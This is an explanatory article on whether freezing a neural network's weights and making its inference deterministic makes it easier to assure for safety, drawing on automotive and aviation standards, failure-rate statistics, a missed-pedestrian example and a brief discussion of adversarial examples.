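# Does freezing a neural network and making it deterministic make it easier to assure for safety?

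## What freezing, determinism and safety assurance mean

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the position of every person in view. It consists of layers of connected units that each do a simple calculation. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's result affects the next. Networks range in size from a few thousand weights to many billions. Carmakers use them to find lanes, vehicles and people on the road. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a less visible use, a network that replaces the position sensor in an electric motor by estimating the rotor's angle from currents and voltages.

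Anyone who sells a car or machine containing a neural network must first show that the product is acceptably safe. For ordinary software, engineers write down what the program should do and check the code against it. A neural network learns from examples, and nobody can read its weights the way they read code. One response is to freeze the network, which means no longer changing it, and make it deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output. The most extreme version builds the weights into the circuits of a chip. Engineers and regulators disagree about how much this helps and what problems it causes when a mistake is found after the sale.

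### Weights, training and inference

The weights usually start as random numbers, and training turns them into useful ones. In the most common form of training, a program gives the network an example that people have labelled with the right answer, measures how far the output is from that answer, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a very large set of examples. Inference means giving the trained network an input and computing its output. This does not by itself change the weights.

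Whether training continues after release is a design decision. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) guidance on machine learning, the *Concept Paper*, distinguishes offline learning, in which developers freeze the model at the end of development, from online learning, in which the weights keep changing with operational data. EASA does not accept online learning "at this stage".

The maker of a frozen network can still replace it by collecting difficult cases from the field, training a new version in the laboratory and installing it. The new version's weights then stay fixed until the next version is installed.

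### Four separate properties

People who call a network "fixed" or "deterministic" may mean any of four things:

- A frozen network is a trained network whose weights do not change in use.
- Deterministic inference means running a network so that the same input and starting state always give the same output, bit for bit.
- Timing determinism is a guaranteed upper limit on how long each output takes.
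- A hardwired network has its weights in a chip's circuits, so that replacing them means replacing the chip.

Official definitions often combine these ideas. The FDA discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, from the US medical regulator, defines a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. This definition combines repeatable output with frozen weights. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an algorithm as deterministic if the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and does not mention time. Aviation engineers also expect determinism to cover timing. FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines it as the ability to produce a predictable outcome, in a specific period of time, with repeatability.

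A frozen language model can produce different outputs from the same input even though its weights are fixed. It is a generative model, a network that produces text, images, plans or trajectories instead of choosing among a few fixed labels. It writes one word or fragment at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every candidate, and the surrounding program picks one. Suppose "brake" gets 0.7 and "slow" gets 0.3. The program will write "brake" every time if it always picks the more probable word, but if it picks at random in those proportions, it will write "slow" in about three runs out of ten, and everything after that word may differ too. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is.

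*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists such deliberate randomness among six obstacles to repeating inference exactly. Some of the others are unintentional. For example, computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The paper gives a remedy for each obstacle; the simplest one for rounding is to do the arithmetic in whole numbers.

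Repeatable output does not require frozen weights either. Suppose a controller keeps learning by a fixed rule while it runs. If engineers reset it to its original weights and feed it the same day's data in the same order, on a computer that adds no variation of its own, its weights will change in the same way and it will give the same outputs.

Whether a system's output is repeatable is separate from whether it arrives on time. A detector may produce exactly the same answer on every run but produce it late on some of them, and a program that draws its output at random can meet a strict deadline every time. Many processors have several cores that share memory and internal connections, and the FAA warns that a task's worst-case execution time may increase significantly when other tasks run on neighbouring cores. A car at 50 km/h travels about four metres during a 300-millisecond delay.

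Hardwiring makes a network's weights permanent, but the network's behaviour can still change, and a program can still sample its output at random. Taalas, a company bought by the chip maker AMD (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026), makes a chip that runs only the language model Llama 3.1 8B. According to heise's *AI inference cast in silicon*, Taalas told reporters that users can adjust how much text the model takes in at once and can fine-tune it with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that add a correction to the built-in ones. Most frozen networks are instead stored in ordinary memory, where the maker can overwrite them. This gives them patchability, the ability to be corrected after sale or deployment.

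### A detector that misses the same pedestrian every time

Suppose a car has a frozen pedestrian detector with deterministic inference. One evening, a road worker crosses in front of it, wearing dark clothes with reflective strips on the arms and legs. The camera records her clearly, but the detector misses her. Engineers later run the recording through the network a thousand times, and it misses her every time.

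The general form of this appears in work on aircraft systems by Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*. A trained network is a function f from a space of inputs X to a space of outputs Y. If f does not change in use, a given input x always gets the same response, and that response is always right or always wrong. Engineers can still speak of a probability of failure, because the world supplies the inputs by chance:

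Pr(failure) = Σ e(x) · Pr(x), with the sum running over every x in X.

Pr(x) is the probability of encountering input x, and e(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If the detector fails on the road worker and people in similar clothing but on nobody else, and they make up one in 5,000 encounters, its failure probability is 0.0002. The only randomness in that figure is in who crosses the road.

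Nobody can work out e(x) for every x in X. Even for grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has 2,467 digits. Engineers therefore test a sample and rely on generalisation, the tendency of a well-trained network to respond correctly to inputs outside its training examples. Generalisation is imperfect, and making the network deterministic does not improve it.

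For this reason EASA defines determinism and predictability separately. A deterministic system gives identical outputs for identical inputs. Predictability is the degree to which someone can correctly forecast a system's state, and missing information or complexity may limit it. The detector is deterministic, but before that evening the only sure way to forecast its output for the road worker was to run her picture through it, and nobody had that picture. A correct output on a similar picture would not have guaranteed a correct one on hers, because determinism only concerns identical inputs. EASA's glossary defines stability as the property that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output, and a deterministic network may lack it.

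A car takes many images of a pedestrian as it approaches her, so it can miss her in some and still detect her. Pai works through a comparable case, an aircraft system that warns pilots of No Entry signs while they taxi. The system examines twelve images and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six. If the miss rate is 0.1 per image and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses is about 0.00005, well below the target of 0.0002. That result depends heavily on independence. Twelve images of the road worker show the same strips on the same limbs, so a frozen network that fails on one may well fail on the rest. If the network always succeeded or failed on all twelve together, the chance of missing her would be the single-image rate of 0.1, about two thousand times higher than if the misses were independent.

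Something similar has happened on a test track. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in which three cars from the 2023 model year approached a crossing dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h). When the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs and joints, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all, whatever the street lighting. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one trial in the study. The institute could not explain the failures. They may come from the sensors and may not involve a neural network.

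Such systems have improved since. In night-time tests by the American motoring organisation AAA, the rate of impact avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. The effect of high-visibility clothing still ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

### Safety cases and operating conditions

Safety assurance means producing evidence and argument that a system's risk is acceptable, though not necessarily zero. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) applies that definition to AI.

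The argument and its evidence form a safety case, which must show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the detector, the main claim might be that the car brakes for pedestrians reliably enough on city streets. Supporting claims would be that the training images cover the range of people found on those streets, that the processor responds in time, that the software passes images on without corrupting them, and that memory faults will be detected. Each claim must be supported by test results or analysis. Some of the evidence may come from formal verification, a mathematical proof that a network meets a stated property for every input in a stated set. In many countries, before a carmaker may sell the car, it also needs type approval, an authority's certificate that the vehicle type meets the regulations.

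A statement of a system's use must include its operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the designers mean the system to work, such as speeds, light levels, weather and types of road. EASA includes the distribution of each parameter as well as its range, so for EASA an ODD covers how often it rains as well as how hard. Pai treats the ODD as the description of X, so the ODD also sets the limits of what the safety case must cover.

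That boundary depends on which parameters the ODD lists. If the detector's ODD lists light, rain and speed but not the reflectivity of clothing, the road worker falls inside every range. EASA calls such an input a novelty, meaning that it lies inside the ODD as written but would lie outside if the ODD included the missing parameter.

### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

Safety engineers distinguish harm caused by systems that break or contain mistakes from harm caused by systems that work as built. Functional safety is the absence of unacceptable risk from hardware or software malfunctions. IEC 61508 covers it across industry, and ISO 26262 covers it in road vehicles. A malfunction in the detector could be a memory cell that flips and corrupts a weight, or a programming error that feeds images to the network upside down.

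The road worker's case involves no such fault. Every weight has the value that training gave it, the processor multiplies correctly, and the code does what its programmers intended. The problem is a functional insufficiency, which is a shortfall in what a system can do, or in what its designers specified, that causes harm although nothing has broken. ISO 21448 covers this kind of problem. Scholz and colleagues explain that the standard's term for the circumstance that exposes the shortfall is "triggering condition", which in this case is the reflective strips.

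The line between the two categories is not sharp. IEC 61508 also includes systematic failures, which follow deterministically from a cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design or something else, such as the manufacturing process. A frozen detector's miss fits that description well, since it recurs whenever the input recurs and restarting the system doesn't remove it. Pai goes further and includes insufficient performance, with a probability, in a fault tree (a diagram of how failures combine into a hazard), which he acknowledges departs from aviation practice. For freezing, how a failure can be fixed matters more than how it is classified. A workshop can fix a corrupted weight by restoring the original. But the detector misses the road worker with its original weights, so fixing that requires different weights or a change elsewhere in the car.

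Two newer documents adapt these ideas to machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of AI systems in vehicles and ISO 21448 to cover those systems' insufficiencies. It also guides developers in building an assurance argument for each project. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a report on functional safety and AI, applies to every industry. It classifies uses of AI by their effect on a safety function and by how well existing standards fit the technology.

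### Three positions on freezing

Some would freeze the network and make it deterministic, because test results describe only the network that engineers tested and, as ISO/IEC warns, continued learning moves behaviour away from what they tested. Sceptics reply that this does little to show that the network is safe, since a repeatable error is still an error and, in the view of Scholz and colleagues, safety depends on how a system handles the unknown. Others would keep the network updatable. They argue that some insufficiencies are discovered only on the road, and that the maker must then be able to retrain, reassess and redeploy the network. ISO/PAS 8800 has a subclause on these steps.

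## The argument that a fixed and repeatable network is easier to assess

The main argument for freezing a network is that, if its weights and outputs cannot vary, whatever engineers learn about it in the laboratory also holds for every copy on the road. Ricardo Camacho of Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, describes the practice in Electronics World's *Ensuring safety in AI/ML-driven embedded systems*. Developers turn the trained network into a static file and give it to auditors, who can test it once and expect it to "behave the same way in all 10 million cars".

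The FAA reasons in a similar way in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which separates frozen networks ("learned" AI) from those that keep learning ("learning" AI). Assessors can examine learned AI as part of the design, but they cannot qualify every version of a system that keeps learning. They would have to assure the learning process itself, which the FAA still regards as a research topic.

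PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft of European guidance on making medicines, is stricter. In critical uses, it would permit only static models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, which rules out large language models. The European Medicines Agency found some support for generative AI when it consulted on the draft, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing the exclusion, so it may not last.

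### Knowing which network is in the car

An assessor first has to know that the network in the product is the one that passed the tests. This is easy to check if the network is frozen. Engineers compute a hash of the network's file, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents, which changes if even a single weight changes. They then compare it with the hash in the test report.

File names and sizes identify a network much less reliably than a hash of its weights. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) covers ten trained networks, several with the same architecture and file size, and uses hashes of their weights to confirm that all ten are different. A network that learned in use would get a new hash with every update, and its test report would soon describe an earlier version.

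A matching hash shows only that the file is the same. Camacho points out that chips handle decimals slightly differently, so a surgical robot might calculate a cut of 0.1000001 millimetres one day and 0.0999999 the next. The test report therefore also has to identify the software and type of chip that run the network.

### Repeating a failed test

When a network fails a test, engineers want to rerun the test, find the cause and later check that their fix worked. With deterministic inference, one run per test is enough. If a model that samples its output at random fails a particular test in one run out of ten, engineers need 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure even once. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a system whose generative model may choose different actions for the same instruction and starting conditions.

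In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often repeated tests of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, gave different results. At one simulated junction, the car avoided a collision in 16 of 20 runs with the same software and scenario. In 187 of 6,158 scenarios, a collision occurred in some runs but not others.

Apollo's planner, the module that chooses the car's path, is deterministic. The variation arose because the other modules send it messages at slightly different moments in each run, so it works from different inputs. Huai and colleagues recorded the messages, reconstructed the planner's inputs and ran the planner alone. This reliably reproduced 658 collision failures and cut the time needed to reproduce failures by 44 to 78 percent.

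Engineers can isolate a deterministic network and repeat its part of a driving test, but they cannot repeat the whole test exactly if the rest of the car is unpredictable. Crane and Nanduri (2025), in *Why Deterministic Execution in ADAS Middleware Matters*, argue for making the rest of the software repeatable too, because otherwise engineers cannot confidently trace a change in the car's behaviour to a change in the code. Their employer, Applied Intuition, sells software that provides this repeatability.

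### Replaying an incident

Suppose the car in the earlier example had hit the road worker. Investigators would want to know what the detector computed in the seconds before. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a log that would let them find out. The log records the software version, inputs and operating conditions for each decision, though the paper notes that such detailed logging may not always be practical. With a complete log and a deterministic network, investigators can recompute every output exactly. *Simulate, Validate, Repeat* (Phillips, 2026) describes a replay tool for this purpose, which also reproduces the original order in which the car's programs ran.

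Investigators can then change one thing at a time. They might remove the reflective strips from the images, or brighten the street, and run the detector again. If the detector now finds the worker, that change is the reason.

A system can replay a run exactly without a deterministic model if it records the model's outputs as well as its inputs. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes this for agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. During replay, the program reads the stored response instead of calling the model again. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) gives conditions under which such a replay is faithful, and they do not include a deterministic model. But a stored response only covers the input that produced it. To learn what a nondeterministic model would have done without the reflective strips, investigators would have to run it many times on the altered images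 and compare how often it failed.

Replaying the network cannot show how other people would have reacted if it had acted differently. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that braking was necessary, since the braking changed what happened next. Investigators have to use a model of the traffic to work out what would have happened without the braking, and the accuracy of their answer is limited by the accuracy of that model.

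### Detecting hardware faults and preventing drift

Repeatable output also gives engineers a simple way to check for hardware faults. If two identical chips run the same network on the same image, their outputs should match bit for bit, and a mismatch means that one of them has a fault. If each chip sampled at random, healthy chips could also disagree. The check can't catch the network's failure to detect the road worker, because both copies make the same mistake.

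Freezing also prevents learning from changing the network in service. The FAA warns that a system that learns in service may adapt in ways that make it perform worse. If the pedestrian detector kept learning separately in each car, a copy that spent the winter on motorways might get worse at recognising children. The maker would also eventually have a different network to assess in each car.

### From failure-free hours to a failure rate

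According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), operating experience matters more for neural networks than for ordinary software because machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance. A short calculation can turn that experience into a failure rate, but only if the system stays the same.

Suppose a network fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and failures are independent. The chance that it runs for n hours without such a failure is e^(−λn). If λ were 3/n or higher, that chance would be at most e^(−3), or about 5 percent. So after n hours without a dangerous failure, engineers can state with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

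IEC 61508, the industrial standard, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, each with a maximum rate of dangerous failure. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists the failure-free hours each level would require. The last two columns below convert these hours into running time.

| Level | Failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours (95% confidence) | One unit running continuously | Each of 10,000 units |
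|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years | 300 hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3,000 hours |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years | 30,000 hours |

The standard sets these rates for complete safety functions, which always include some hardware, and sets no explicit numerical target for software. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* that software still has an implicit target, because a function cannot be more reliable than the software it depends on.

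The table also shows why identical copies are valuable. One machine could never run long enough to demonstrate SIL 3, but 10,000 machines could do it in about four months of continuous operation. Their hours can be added together only if they all run the same network.

### Why a new network cannot simply inherit the hours

The λ in the calculation applies to only one network. Retraining produces a different function, which may be wrong on inputs that the old one got right, and the old network's record gives no upper bound on the number of such inputs.

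Retraining can push a network over a safety limit by introducing very few new errors. Suppose a detector processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and retraining introduces a dangerous error on one image in a billion. That comes to 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, 360 times the SIL 3 limit. A laboratory test on a million new images would have about one chance in a thousand of including any of these errors.

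Frequent updates therefore weaken this kind of evidence. If 10,000 machines run continuously and receive a new network every 30 days, each version runs for a total of 7.2 million hours. Even with no failures, those hours would support an upper bound on the failure rate of only about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The FAA requires safety assurance for each new version of a learned system, and notes that this limits how often a maker can update it.

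If the network fails during the count, the maker can leave it unchanged and keep the hours already counted, but one failure raises the 95 percent bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so SIL 3 now requires 47 million hours. The maker would also be knowingly running a network with a dangerous flaw. If it corrects the network, the count starts again. Statisticians have developed ways to count part of the previous version's record towards a new one, but these require some reason to believe that the new version is no worse.

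### How far a car would have to drive

The best-known use of this arithmetic is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research organisation. It estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph day and night would take 12.5 years.

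At that speed, 275 million miles takes 11 million hours, so the human rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The SIL 3 limit is nearly three times as strict, though it applies to dangerous failures rather than deaths.

Real cars will sometimes be involved in fatal crashes, and estimating a fatality rate takes much more driving than putting an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human fatality rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles would be enough to put an upper limit on the injury rate.

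In December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones objected on a system-safety mailing list to the assumption of only a hundred cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and 275 million in under six months. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND study was about whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A large fleet can supply the evidence quickly, but it exposes the public to the risk while doing so.

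Strigini also thinks it is unrealistic to start from mileage alone, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that justify some confidence beforehand. Driving then adds to that confidence, sometimes by very little. In 1993 he and Bev Littlewood showed that for an airliner with a target of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour, flying before certification added almost nothing to what its makers could already claim.

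### From errors on images to failures of a system

Since few makers can collect 30 million hours before a product goes on sale, engineers also try to connect a system's failure rate to errors they can measure in the laboratory. Pai does this for the aircraft system that warns pilots of No Entry signs. His safety analysis allows 4 missed signs per 10,000 flights. A flight passes two signs on average, so the target is 0.0002 misses per sign. If misses were independent, the system would meet that target as long as the network missed the sign in no more than 12.4 percent of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent to leave a margin.

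He then works out how many test images this takes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the error rate in a sample is likely to stray from the true one:

number of images ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the two rates, and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With ε at 0.012, half the margin, and δ at 0.001, the test needs 26,393 images. A computer can process that many in an afternoon. The result applies to the product only if the product contains the network that engineers tested, so this approach depends on freezing as much as the first one does.

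This result is much weaker than it may look. It requires the test images to be independent and representative, but successive images of one sign, like those of the road worker, are not independent. Pai therefore uses the calculation to set requirements, and says that engineers must use realistic, correlated image sequences to verify that the system meets them. His target is also modest, because the failure would have only minor effects. Making ε ten times smaller would require a hundred times as many images.

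### When the calculation applies

Ladkin sets out conditions that software must meet before anyone can use its failure-free hours in this way. One is that its response depends only on the current input, not on what it did before. He doubts that much safety-related software literally satisfies this condition. An operating system, for example, is affected by everything that has happened since it started. A frozen detector that handles each image separately satisfies the condition, so in this respect it suits the statistics unusually well. A network that carries information from one moment to the next satisfies it only if engineers regularly reset the network and treat everything between two resets as a single input.

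Another condition is that someone notices every failure, and freezing the network doesn't help with that. If the detector misses a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb, there is no crash and probably no record. Salako and Muhammad found that logs can also lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions if they count a classifier's errors without separating false alarms from misses, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

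The most demanding condition is that the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the operating record. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that a similar distribution is not good enough. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The software may have a spotless record in an old application where that combination never came up, yet fail each time it comes up in a new one.

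The road worker is a comparable case. If a city issues clothing like hers to all its road crews, and people dressed that way go from one in 5,000 encounters to one in 500, the detector's failure probability rises from 0.0002 to 0.002. The network hasn't changed, but its operating record now understates the risk by a factor of ten.

Even a change for the better makes old evidence less useful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an unchanged self-driving car in one city as winter turns to summer. The share of difficult situations falls from 14 to 9 percent, and the assessor is 90 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as before. Under the paper's deliberately cautious method, 1,000 failure-free winter situations replace only about 120 summer ones.

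Strigini accepts that the assumption of an unchanging system and environment is normally false, but still finds the calculation useful because it shows what a given amount of evidence could support in the best conditions. Many safety claims lack enough support even then. Regulators who favour fixed networks do not rely on the assumption. The PIC/S draft tells manufacturers to monitor whether a model's inputs are drifting, and to consider retesting the model whenever they change the process or the objects it examines. The FAA expects developers to consider the full range of conditions over the product's life before approval and to monitor the system in service afterwards.

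## The argument that repeatability leaves the main risk in place

Sceptics accept that freezing lets assessors know which network is in the car and that determinism lets engineers repeat a failed test, but they object that neither shows whether the network has learned the right thing. The detector that misses the road worker would pass a hash check and produce bit-for-bit identical outputs on two chips. Sceptics think such errors make up most of the risk, and some argue that running one unchanging network in every car increases that risk.

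### No line of code to check

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires engineers working on the most critical software to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace each piece of code back to a requirement (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). Code that no requirement explains counts as a defect even if it works correctly.

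If a car must sound a warning when an obstacle is closer than ten metres, a reviewer of ordinary software can find the line that compares the distance with ten. The reviewer can see whether that number is wrong or whether another line switches the warning off. If the car must detect pedestrians with a neural network, no single weight encodes that requirement, because training adjusted all the weights together to reduce the error on its examples. A reviewer can check the program that multiplies the weights, but this doesn't show that the network detects pedestrians, since the same program could run a network that detects only bicycles.

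Freezing the weights does not make them readable. EASA has published two joint reports on the problem with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops software for autonomous flight. The second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), points out that a deterministic network always has a complete explanation, because anyone can go through its calculations one by one. If the network has millions of weights, that explanation does not help a human reader.

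The same report, quoted by Zietsman, calls the link between requirements and implementation "statistical rather than deterministic". Zietsman gives two reasons why tracing between them fails: the weights do not follow from the requirements, and some models give different outputs for the same input. Deterministic inference removes only the second problem.

Coverage, a common measure of how thoroughly software has been tested, also stops being useful. With ordinary software, engineers record which parts of the code their tests have run, since a line that has never run may hide an error. In a neural network, every input exercises every unit to some degree, so one photograph of an empty road would exercise the whole pedestrian detector. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore reach 100 percent coverage.

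Tracing code back to requirements is meant to expose behaviour that nobody asked for, and networks can acquire such behaviour in training. Cima and colleagues show an aircraft detector identifying a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included the R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped part. An engineer would not write a rule that cones are helicopters, and a reviewer would find such a rule in hand-written code. If the detector is frozen and deterministic, it will repeat the mistake whenever it receives that image.

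### A guarantee about the average

EASA and Daedalean propose to base assurance on the training data and the learning process instead. Engineers show that their data represent the conditions of use, then derive a limit on the network's average error:

average error in use < average error measured in development + ε

The average in use covers all the inputs the system will meet, weighted by how often they occur. The term ε allows for inputs that were not in the data, and it shrinks as the amount of data grows. Cima and colleagues argue that this gives a stronger overall explanation than anyone can give for a complex human decision. That is a fair reply to critics who demand line-by-line tracing, since nobody can trace a pilot's judgement to a written requirement either.

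But the detector could meet a limit on its average failure probability while missing everyone dressed like the road worker. Those misses add only 0.0002 to the average, so the total could still be below a limit of 0.001. Engineers could set a separate requirement for people in reflective clothing and test the detector against it, but only if they thought of that case beforehand.

Other methods fill only part of the gap. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that formal verification becomes computationally intractable for large networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a review of certification methods that found none sufficient at every level of criticality. Tracing a system's operating conditions down to the neural networks inside it also remains a key challenge, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

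Aviation regulators treat freezing as only a starting point. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first exclude even frozen networks from the two most critical of aviation's five assurance levels. The planned first edition of ED-324, an international standard for machine learning in aviation, has the same limit. In the United States, the FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small frozen network that recommends cruising altitudes. Collins chose that function because it was low-risk, with a pilot deciding whether to follow the advice.

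### One blind spot in every car

Different human drivers make different mistakes. A driver looking at a phone may miss the road worker, but the next driver will probably see her. If every car has the same frozen detector and one misses her, the next probably will too.

This does not change the average number of errors. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 cars passes 200,000 pedestrians a day. With a failure probability of 0.0002, the cars miss about 40 of them, whether they all have the same blind spot or each has a different one. But if clothing like hers becomes ten times as common, cars with identical networks will miss about 400 people a day. If each car had a different blind spot, very few cars would have this one, and the total would stay close to 40.

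Installing a spare is the usual way to protect a system against failure, but a second chip running an identical copy of the network also helps only against hardware faults. If two detectors each fail with probability 0.0002 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.00000004. Two copies of one deterministic network, given the same image, both fail with probability 0.0002, which is 5,000 times higher.

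A second network with different weights is more useful. Cima and colleagues think different models will probably behave differently on data unlike their training data. But their failures may still overlap. If neither network's training images included anyone dressed like the road worker, both may miss her. Suppose the second network misses a third of the people that the first one misses. The chance that both fail is then about 0.00007, so adding the second network makes a miss three times less likely, rather than the 5,000 times less likely it would be if the failures were independent.

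Determinism guarantees the same output only for identical inputs, and two cars never record exactly the same image. How many cars share an error therefore depends on its cause. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which may disappear if a single pixel changes, from errors in regions of the input space where training data were sparse or the task is harder. A car that makes an isolated error will probably correct it in the next image, and other cars may never make it. The detector had too little training data on cases like the road worker, so it fails on image after image and in car after car. Errors of this second kind are also the most likely to last long enough to cause a crash.

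Supporters of fixed networks can fairly claim that shared errors are easier to investigate and correct. If a fleet repeatedly misses people in the same clothing, investigators have a pattern to find, whereas forty unrelated misses would be much harder to explain. Once engineers understand the error, a single new network could correct it in every car, if the maker can install it.

### A fixed target for attackers

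An attacker can search for changes to an input that make a network fail. The altered input, such as a road sign with a carefully designed sticker on it, is called an adversarial example. With a copy of the network, the attacker can try a pattern, measure how far it lowers the network's confidence, keep the changes that help and repeat the process thousands of times in private.

Deterministic inference makes this search easier, because any difference in the result must come from the change in the pattern. A successful pattern then threatens every car that runs the same network. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that determinism in language models makes an exploit reliably reproducible once someone has found it.

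Attacks are harder to carry out in the physical world. A sticker has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so exact repeatability helps an attacker less than it does with a text prompt, which the attacker can copy character for character.

Adding randomness would be a weak defence, though. A pattern that fools a randomised detector nine times out of ten is almost as dangerous as one that always works. If the outcomes are independent, even a pattern that works only one time in ten has an 88 percent chance of fooling at least one of the next 20 cars.

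The greater problem is that the cars are identical and stay that way. An updatable network is also a fixed target between updates, but the maker can shorten the time an attack is useful by updating the network sooner. If the weights are hardwired, an attack may keep working until workshops have replaced the chip in every car. Even a new network may be vulnerable to the same attack, because adversarial examples sometimes work on several networks trained for the same task.

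### When the surroundings change

A frozen network reflects the world as it was when engineers collected the training data. Afterwards, manufacturers introduce new types of vehicle, authorities change road signs, and camera lenses become scratched. Such changes can cause distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those its developers used to train and test it. The limit on average error no longer applies after such a shift. Cima and colleagues call it a crucial assumption that development and operational data come from the same distribution.

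Engineers can correct some changes in an image before it reaches the network, for example by using a program to brighten a dark image to the usual level. But Cima and colleagues warn that the corrected image may contain less information than one taken in good light. Its brightness is back within the normal range, but it now differs from normal images in some other property, which engineers may not be monitoring.

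Under DO-330, the standard for tools that help engineers develop or check aircraft software, a tool does not automatically keep its qualification when it moves to a new environment, even if the tool itself has not changed. Zietsman explains that the applicant has to show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one.

Recent driving experiments give an idea of how large the effect can be. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports closed-loop tests, in which a network's decisions determine where the car goes next. A network trained in Boston and moved unchanged to Singapore failed in 57.7 percent of runs, and one moved from Singapore to Boston failed in 63.3 percent. Adapting the networks to their new cities cut the failure rates to 7.7 and 13.6 percent. Most failures before adaptation did not involve a collision. In Singapore, the network left the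 road in 36.0 percent of runs, ran out of time in 20.5 percent and had a collision in 3.9 percent.

Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, used recorded drives instead. They compared each planned path with the path the car had actually taken, and checked whether the plan would have led to a collision. Dense fog, changes in brightness and sensor noise can sharply increase a network's errors, and mistakes in perception can carry through to the planned path.

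These tests are severe because traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, and no sensible manufacturer would sell a car for one city based only on tests in the other. The experiments show that good results in one set of conditions can be weak evidence of good results in another, but they do not measure how quickly a network's performance declines as signs change and cameras age in the city it was trained for. That decline may be much smaller and harder to notice.

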